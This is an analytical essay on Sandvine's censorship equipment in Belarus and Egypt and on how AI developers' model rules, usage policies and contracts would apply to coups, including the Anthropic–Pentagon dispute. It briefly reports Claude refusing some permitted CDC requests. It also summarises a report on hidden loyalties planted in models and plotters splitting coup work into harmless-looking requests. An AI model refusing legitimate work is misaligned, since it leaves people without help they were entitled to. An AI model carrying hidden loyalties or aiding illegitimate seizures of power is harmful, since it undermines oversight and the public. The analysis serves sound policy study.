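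Belarus asked for bids in 2018, saying it needed help with "countering violations" online. Jet Infosystems, a Russian supplier, won a $2.5 million contract and provided Sandvine's equipment to the National Traffic Exchange Center, a state agency that manages all internet traffic entering and leaving the country. Sandvine also dealt with Belarus directly, and in May 2020 its representatives demonstrated the equipment to a government security team.

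Bloomberg's *Belarusian Officials Shut Down Internet With Technology Made by U.S. Firm* describes how Sandvine's ethics committee used World Bank scores for things like free expression and the rule of law to identify risky sales. If a country scored low, the committee had to approve certain sales, and the reseller or the customer had to sign a certificate promising not to use the technology to violate human rights. A low score therefore did not necessarily prevent a sale.

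On 9 August 2020, as Belarusians voted on whether to keep President Alexander Lukashenko, they lost access to thousands of websites, including Google, Facebook, Twitter and the BBC. The Internet Society says the blocked sites included Zubr.in, where voters reported breaches of electoral law. Most of the blocking lasted about three days. Police were attacking protesters, and witnesses could not immediately post their footage. Many people got around the blocks with Psiphon, an anti-censorship tool whose users in Belarus rose from a few thousand to more than 1.7 million by 11 August, nearly a fifth of the population.

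The authorities blamed a cyberattack. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, found signs of deep packet inspection but did not identify the manufacturer. Bloomberg named Sandvine on 28 August, citing government documents and two people familiar with the matter. Sandvine declined to comment and referred the reporter to its ethics page.

### From "world police" to breach of contract

After the report, employees in Canada, Sweden and the United States complained to their managers. Some had learned of the Belarus work from the press. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, asked the Treasury to investigate whether Sandvine had broken US sanctions, which since 2006 had barred American companies from supplying goods or services for Lukashenko's benefit. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, also criticised the sale. A group of Belarusians in the United States asked Sandvine's owner, the private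 equity firm Francisco Partners, to recall the equipment.

On 10 September Sandvine's executives defended the work in a conference call with staff, and Bloomberg obtained a recording. They said the equipment was filtering about 40% of the traffic in and out of Belarus. Alexander Haväng, the chief technology officer, acknowledged that the government might be using it to block websites and messaging apps, but said the company had concluded that access to particular material online was not a human right. "We don't want to play world police," he said, adding that each sovereign country should set its own policy. Mark Driedger, the chief operating officer, warned employees that they could lose their jobs if they spoke publicly about the work.

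Haväng assumes it is clear who may set policy for the country. In Belarus that was in dispute, and the blocking made it harder for voters to challenge the official election result. A supplier that leaves such decisions to "the country" in practice leaves them to whoever controls the traffic exchange.

Five days later Sandvine reversed its position. Gallagher reported for Bloomberg on 15 September that, according to the company, a preliminary investigation had found "custom code" inserted in its products to "thwart the free flow of information" during the election. Sandvine called this a human rights violation that had triggered the "automatic termination" of the licence. It said the licence prohibited any action that supported or enabled "the commission of individual human rights violations". Sandvine also said it would stop selling its products in Belarus, according to the Business & Human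 Rights Resource Centre's *Sandvine's response to allegations*.

The custom code may be real, but it probably doesn't explain the reversal. Blocking websites was a standard function of the equipment, and the executives had already accepted that Belarus might be using it for that. NetBlocks' *Internet disruption hits Belarus on election day* (2020) reports that the filtering matched parts of domain names, a rarely used function built into network filtering devices. Blaming inserted code let Sandvine present the customer as having tampered with a harmless product. The company's bigger change was to treat blocking access to information as a human rights violation, after denying the previous week that it was one.

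Sandvine based the termination on breach of contract, not on who had won the election. At the time, the White House had called the vote fraudulent, but the United States had not yet withdrawn its recognition of Lukashenko as the elected president. After the United States did so, Sandvine (2020) applauded the decision in a statement on 25 September but still gave breach of contract as its reason for ending the licence.

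### What kept working

Ending the licence stopped software updates and technical help but did not disable the equipment, which a Sandvine spokesman said would remain usable in the short term. On 25 September the company was still demanding that the exchange return the equipment. The exchange had little reason to comply, since the machines were in its own data centres and its government was unwilling to help an American supplier.

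Losing updates would have mattered more over time, because inspection equipment recognises apps by patterns in their traffic, and these change as developers update the apps. Sandvine's *End User License Agreement* (2023) warns that without a subscription, a customer's lists of such patterns "may quickly become out of date, obsolete and ineffective". Outdated lists would make it harder to block a messaging app that was trying to disguise itself, but officials could still block a newspaper's website by entering its address.

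The 2023 agreement, written three years after the Belarus case, gives Sandvine the right to disable a product, temporarily or permanently, if the customer breaches the terms. Customers are also expected to run licence software that reports their usage to Sandvine online, or to supply the figures about every 90 days if they keep the system offline. The right to disable a product is very useful if the supplier still has a working connection to the equipment, but a state agency that expects trouble can cut that connection. Google had a much stronger position in Afghanistan in 2021 because it kept the government's mailboxes on its own servers.

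### Egypt and the American restrictions

Other governments also used Sandvine's equipment this way. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Sandvine devices blocking political and human rights content in Egypt and Turkey. Sandvine called the findings "false, misleading and technically inaccurate". In October 2020, *Sandvine's technology used to censor the internet in over a dozen countries* (Schwartz, 2020) listed 15 more countries where Bloomberg had found such use, including Egypt and Turkey. Yet Sandvine was still supplying Egypt's government more than three years later.

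In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List. This meant that anyone sending Sandvine goods or technology covered by US export rules needed a licence, which the government would normally refuse. The Federal Register (2024) notice gave Egypt's censorship and its targeting of activists as the reason. Bloomberg Law's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024) described the company as in crisis from then on.

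Sandvine got new owners that summer, and in September it announced that it would leave every non-democratic country. In the statement, which AppLogic Networks still has on its website, Sandvine said it had already left 32 countries and would leave another 24. It would stop serving Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025 and leave the rest by the end of that year. It also admitted that it had responded to earlier reports of misuse with the "legal and technological methods" available to it, and that these had not been enough.

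On 21 October 2024 the Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the Entity List. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said in *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* that the case showed how the list could shape corporate behaviour. That seems right, since eight months of restrictions had achieved what years of research and complaints had not. But the department lifted the restrictions five months before Sandvine was due to stop serving the government that had prompted the listing. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms but warned in *Proceed with caution* (2024) against setting a precedent for removing companies too early.

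The company took the name AppLogic Networks in March 2025. It describes itself as a new entity with a new chief executive, though that chief executive is Driedger, who in 2020 warned employees against speaking out. In January 2026, AppLogic Networks' *Putting Business Integrity into Action* (2026) announced that Sandvine had completed its exit from more than 20 non-democracies on 31 December.

Eleven rights groups and news outlets were not satisfied, and in a letter of 12 February they asked for evidence that Sandvine had left Egypt and for an account of any equipment still there (CPJ, *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom*, 2026). They counted at least 630 blocked websites in the country, but other companies make similar products, so the blocking does not show that Egypt was still using Sandvine's equipment. AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine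 did business in Egypt or owned any hardware there. But customers own the machines they have bought, so old equipment could still be running in Egypt, as it was in Minsk after Sandvine ended its contract.

### Which countries count as democracies

Sandvine decided which countries to leave using the 2023 Democracy Index from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. It also consulted US State Department human rights reports, Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index and Freedom House's internet freedom scores. The Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 10 on their elections, civil liberties, government, political participation and political culture, and sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes.

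Sandvine said it would leave all countries that the index categorised as "non-democratic", but the index has no category with that name. The term could cover hybrid regimes as well as authoritarian ones. In 2026 AppLogic Networks said it did no business in countries "deemed authoritarian" by leading indices, while its *Our Commitment* refers more loosely to "democratically aligned countries". The difference matters for customers in countries such as Turkey, a hybrid regime in the 2023 index, where Citizen Lab had found Sandvine devices blocking political content. Sandvine's statement named only Egypt among the 56 countries, so outsiders could not check which countries it had counted as non-democratic.

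A coup would lower a country's score only when the next annual edition of the index came out, and it would not necessarily move the country into another category. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in July 2021, and the index reclassified the country from a flawed democracy to a hybrid regime in the edition published the following February. A supplier following the index would have seen no change for about half a year, and would then have had to leave only if it counted hybrid regimes as non-democratic. Sandvine was using the 2023 edition in September 2024, so its list did not reflect anything that had happened in 2024.

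Belarus, Myanmar and Afghanistan were all rated authoritarian before the crises of 2020 and 2021, so a company that refused to sell to authoritarian regimes would not have been supplying their governments. The main advantage of a democracy list is that it helps a company refuse a sale, which is much easier than recovering equipment. The list is far less useful to a company that is already in a country when soldiers take over, because it rates a political system over a year and does not identify which of two rival governments is entitled to give orders.

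It is also a blunt status-based rule, since it excludes a whole country for the kind of government it has. In Egypt, internet providers that use Sandvine's products to block malware lose access to them, as do the state's censors. Sandvine accepted that drawback after concluding that it could not reliably police what customers did with its products. AppLogic Networks' *Why responsible technology requires more than good intentions* also refers to the company's "investment in Freedom House", one of the organisations that rate its markets. There is no sign that this has affected any score, but the company could avoid a potential conflict of interest by supporting a charity that does not grade the countries where it wants to sell.

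### Breach of contract as grounds for cutting off a government

Sandvine's licence gave it grounds to end the contract without judging who had won the Belarusian election. The company only had to show that the agency had used the equipment to stop people from reading the news and contacting each other. The same clause would have applied to a president who had won fairly and then blocked the opposition's websites. This conduct-based rule also had the advantage that the customer had agreed to it in advance.

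The facts may be easier to establish than a government's legitimacy, but someone still has to judge whether they amount to a human rights violation. Sandvine's executives gave opposite answers within five days. The 2023 agreement removes some of the doubt by naming the human rights treaties that customers must respect. It also lets Sandvine terminate even if the customer was following its government's orders, which rules out Haväng's defence that each country sets its own policy. But another clause allows lawful surveillance of specific people to investigate "violations of law, order, or regulation", and a regime that has criminalised protest could easily claim that its surveillance qualifies. Termination is also at Sandvine's sole discretion, so nothing obliges it to act when a more valuable customer does the same thing.

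This discretion seems to have mattered. The blocking had mostly ended by 12 August, more than a month before Sandvine ended the licence, so the termination came too late to help the people who had lost access during the protests. Sandvine acted after press reports, a staff revolt and a senator's request for a sanctions investigation, and it stayed in Egypt until export restrictions threatened its business. Belarus may also have been easier to give up, because the whole contract was worth $2.5 million and politicians from both American parties were condemning the Belarusian government.

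Timing was the bigger problem, and better contract terms would not have solved it. When Sandvine demonstrated its product to a security team in Minsk in May 2020, it already had reason to expect a contested election and a government willing to censor. AppLogic Networks now licenses its blocking and redirection features separately, so it can sell a network operator traffic management without the features most open to abuse. This safeguard is more promising than a termination clause because it works before any harm occurs. In Belarus, it would have helped only if Sandvine had been prepared to lose the sale, since a government that asked for help "countering violations" probably wanted the equipment for blocking.

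## What AI developers' own rules say about seizures of power

Sandvine's machines blocked whatever address an official entered, but AI developers train language models to refuse some requests. Developers therefore write two sets of rules that could matter in a coup. One describes how a model should behave, whoever is using it, and the other covers which countries, companies and government agencies the developer will supply.

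### The argument for training models to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue for such rules in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep government offices running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Davidson and colleagues worry most that a leader could replace these people with AI systems that never refuse.

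The authors describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state could openly order that military or government AI systems be loyal to him personally, and not to the law.
- Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model. If that model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons, while everyone else had weaker ones.

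They want developers to train models not to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, stop their own staff from tampering with the models, and share access to the strongest systems widely enough that no small group has a monopoly.

The argument is most convincing for AI that does the work of soldiers and officials on a large scale, and weaker for a chatbot that helps a colonel draft a speech he could write himself. It also depends on a model being able to recognise that it is being used in a coup. A plotter could split the work into harmless-looking requests for things like a duty roster, a map of the capital's bridges or a curfew notice.

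A government defending itself against a coup needs much the same help as the people attempting it. Both want to move troops and secure the television station. A model that refused both would hurt whichever side relied on it more, which could easily be the elected government. So a rule against helping with coups needs some way to distinguish the people attempting one from the government resisting it.

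### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It describes the character and behaviour the company wants the models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Like the Forethought report, its section on concentrations of power makes the point that soldiers and officials used to act as a check by refusing to take part. Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to provide the same check.

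To judge whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately, Claude is supposed to consider three questions:

- *Process.* Is the person using methods that people widely recognise as fair, such as winning an election, or relying on fraud, coercion, deception or a way around the constitution?
- *Accountability.* Can courts, elections, the press or other institutions still check this power, or has it escaped them?
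- *Transparency.* Is the person acting openly, or depending on concealment?

Myanmar's coup clearly fails the tests of process and accountability. The transparency test is less useful there, because the army announced its state of emergency to the whole country. In Belarus, the result of the process test depends on whether officials counted the votes honestly, which the two sides disputed. But Claude could have learned a good deal about accountability from the police violence and the blocked websites.

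Anthropic mostly asks Claude to weigh considerations like these against each other, but it also sets a few absolute limits. One is that Claude must never help anyone "seize illegitimate forms of extreme societal, military, or economic control", even if Anthropic asks. The limit does not mention coups by name. A junta taking command of a whole country would presumably count, but the word "extreme" makes it less clear whether a president staying on for six months after his term ends would. Claude would have to judge that case using the three questions. The limit also restricts only Claude's own actions, so it does not require Claude to try to stop a coup.

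In practice, Claude decides during the conversation whether a seizure of power is legitimate, using what it learned in training and whatever it can find out. None of the three questions refers to a ruling by the African Union or the UN, though Claude could treat one as evidence about process. A bigger problem is that Claude may not know about the coup at all. If soldiers took over last week, the news is not in its training data, and its only source may be a user who introduces himself as the acting interior minister. Claude would probably do better with requests that look harmful under any government, such as finding the home addresses of people who attended a protest.

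Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it. This gap is significant because soldiers and intelligence agencies are the customers most likely to use specialised models.

Critics have also asked who checks Anthropic. A group of writers argued in Lawfare that Anthropic overstates the constitution's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape Claude lies. The Oversight Board, which reviewed Facebook's suspension of Trump, objected in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic gives directions to a model but no assurances to users, who have no way to object if the model fails them. The Board is hardly neutral about whether technology companies need outside oversight, but its objection is right. An election official whom Claude wrongly refused to help during a disputed count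 would have no similar body to appeal to.

Developers can also change their rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thought it too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is "at best a second draft", but noted that Anthropic had left open how amendments would work. A company under pressure from its own government might want to amend its rules quickly.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

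OpenAI is more reluctant to let a model judge whether power is legitimate. Its Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which models follow the Spec first and then applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. OpenAI explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

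OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. It is now based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the "red line" principles entirely unchanged.

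Those red lines, as they stood in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), do not mention coups. They rule out using the models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity, persecution and mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. The ban on persecution would apply to a junta that wanted a list of opposition members to arrest, and the principle on civic participation might apply to one that cancelled an election. Because these rules are about conduct, OpenAI could apply them without deciding whether the junta was the government. They give a model no guidance on a quick, bloodless takeover.

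The new Spec warns that a model that acts on its own conclusion about people's true wishes, or about the direction society ought to take, puts its judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI wants GPT to point out consequences and help people reflect, then leave the choice to them. This works well in one of OpenAI's own examples, a user about to send an angry email, but it is less reassuring when an officer asks for help with a takeover, because the people who would lose their say are not in the conversation.

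OpenAI's chain of command has a similar weakness because it ranks people by their role in the product, as developer or user. Someone who takes over a ministry's account therefore gets the user's authority, unless OpenAI or the developer intervenes. Google removed this risk in Kabul by locking the ministries' accounts.

Mowshowitz also noticed, and disliked, that OpenAI's top-level rules in the Spec, which no user can override, now put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private information or violating applicable laws. After a coup, those two priorities could conflict. Protecting private information would help former officials whose names are in a ministry's files. But "applicable laws" may by then include the junta's decrees, and Telenor cited local law as a reason to hand over customer records in Myanmar.

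OpenAI's approach is better in a case like Belarus in August 2020, where a model that made a confident claim about the vote count could do serious damage if it was wrong. Anthropic's seems better suited to an open military takeover, where what has happened is clear from the news and a model that declines to judge will serve whoever has access to the account.

### Usage policies and government contracts

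Usage policies apply to customers, and a company's staff enforce them, usually by warning a user or closing an account. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by the end of 2025 all banned conduct that a coup might involve. Anthropic banned incitement to violence, election interference, and surveillance or censorship on a government's behalf. OpenAI banned violence and election interference, and required its approval for national security or intelligence work. Google banned violent extremism and deceptive claims about governmental or democratic processes.

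None of these provisions mentions coups or refers to a regional or UN ruling. Each company decides for itself whether a customer has broken them. Facebook was in a similar position when it suspended Trump, except that it could refer the case to its Oversight Board.

Government customers often get different terms. Anthropic has said since 2024 that it may relax its policy for selected agencies, based on factors including how far independent and democratic checks constrain the agency. This is the closest any of these policies comes to a test of legitimacy. Anthropic applies it before a sale, when refusing is easiest, and has not said what it would do if those checks disappeared during a contract.

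The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms Anthropic gave the US Department of Defense. By January 2026, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits cover much of the danger described in the Forethought report, though Anthropic did not present them as a rule about coups. Someone seizing power in Washington would want weapons that need no soldiers and a way to watch the whole population. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it would not have helped people in a country like Myanmar.

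### Which countries and owners can buy

Developers also publish lists of the countries where people may use their models. In 2025, OpenAI's list included Myanmar and Afghanistan but Anthropic's did not, and neither included Belarus. Both companies are American and follow the same sanctions law, so the law alone can't explain why they differed over Myanmar and Afghanistan. Anthropic has cited legal, regulatory and security risks for the regions it does not support, but neither company gave reasons for each country.

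Both lists included Niger and Gabon, where soldiers had overthrown the government in 2023, so a coup was evidently not enough to exclude a country. Including them may be sensible, because a country list is a poor way to act against a junta. Leaving Myanmar off Anthropic's list denies Claude to students and exiled journalists' colleagues in Yangon, while the army can probably get access through a company abroad. But if a country is off the list before a coup, the developer has no government customers there whose access it must suddenly reconsider.

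Sanctions lists are narrower than the company's own country list. An American developer would need to be very careful about supplying Min Aung Hlaing, who is under US sanctions, or the companies he controls. In Afghanistan, the Treasury's general licence would let a developer's lawyers approve a contract with the health ministry that the country list rules out.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not support, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

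Anthropic's rule is status-based, and Telenor's sale shows why ownership can matter. But a coup in a supported country would not trigger the rule. A state phone company there would still belong to the state the day after the coup, and its headquarters would still be in a supported region. The rule would apply only after Anthropic removed the country from its list.

### What a developer can take back

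A developer has the most control over a model it hosts on its own servers. It can close one agency's account, block a whole country or restore access later, and nobody in the country has to carry out the decision. Google's lock on the Afghan mailboxes worked for the same reason.

A developer has almost no control over a model whose weights it has published. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. OpenAI released such models in August 2025. A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer can't recall the files, and a user with some technical skill can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Sandvine could at least stop sending updates to Belarus, but a downloaded model keeps working without updates. Newer models will overtake it, though.

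Models on a government's own systems are the least certain case, because it depends on who runs the servers and on the contract. The best evidence comes from the Californian lawsuit. Officials had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not:

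- It only provides the model to the department or its main contractor, and afterwards cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.
- The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and the cloud companies test before they use it.
- Anthropic cannot see what the department's users ask. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.
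- Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the department's usage policy, which is purely a contractual limit.

If a general took over a government that ran Claude in this way, Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, stop giving technical help, and sue, though a lawsuit might achieve little. It could not switch off the model the general already had, and it might not know what he was using it for. A cloud company that hosted the model might be able to cut off his access, unless his soldiers controlled the building where the servers were.

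The model's training would remain. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nobody at Anthropic had intervened to cause the refusals, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. After a coup, such built-in refusals could be useful, because a model trained not to help persecute people would, if the training held, keep refusing under the new government. For a government that runs its own copy, the rules about the model's behaviour may therefore be the only ones that still have any effect. A government that knows this will ask for a model with fewer refusals before it signs the contract.

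### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The two had been working together on good terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it had won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

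Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic thought AI made things possible "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people. This argument would be even stronger under a contested government, which might write the law itself.

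The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth did not want a supplier to have "veto power" over the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No government would want to depend on such a call during a war, or on a supplier that might decide during a crisis that the government was no longer legitimate. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

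#### What the government threatened and did

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

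Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. He told the company to be helpful during that period or face "major civil and criminal consequences". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

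The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and within a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off or suspended access. The Pentagon had a replacement almost immediately, as OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". One developer's refusal will not stop a government that can buy a similar model from a competitor, which is a problem for any plan that relies on companies to resist a seizure of power individually.

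The government's conduct suggests it did not think Anthropic was a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, the White House was discussing with Anthropic how to use the company's new Mythos model.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two places because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. The court in California ruled on 27 August and accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage to a disagreement. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the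 government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The court also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The ruling did not settle Anthropic's other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security, which was still before a federal appeals court in Washington. Soon after the ruling, Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

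On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation, two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation. In their view, the President and the Secretary of War were the ones who should balance the risks.

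The two courts disagree much less about the facts than about the government's motive and how far judges should defer to the government. The Californian court considered the claim that Anthropic could sabotage a deployed model, and the evidence against that claim was undisputed. The appeals court also considered refusals that Anthropic had in fact trained into the model beforehand. Its ruling is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that models will refuse to help with a coup, because it accepts a model's built-in refusals as part of the case for excluding its developer.

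This was a dispute between an elected government and a supplier, not a coup, and the supplier could go to court, criticise the President and keep most of its private customers. Even so, the government went from an ultimatum to a federal ban in three days, while Anthropic took six months to win its first final ruling against the government. A government that had just seized power in the developer's home country would have the same powers, and would probably face fewer judges willing to rule against it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he did not carry out, is the most worrying in that situation, because the Act would force the company to keep supplying a government it wanted to leave.

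On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, arguing that it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the supply-risk label will continue to bar the military and its contractors from using Claude.
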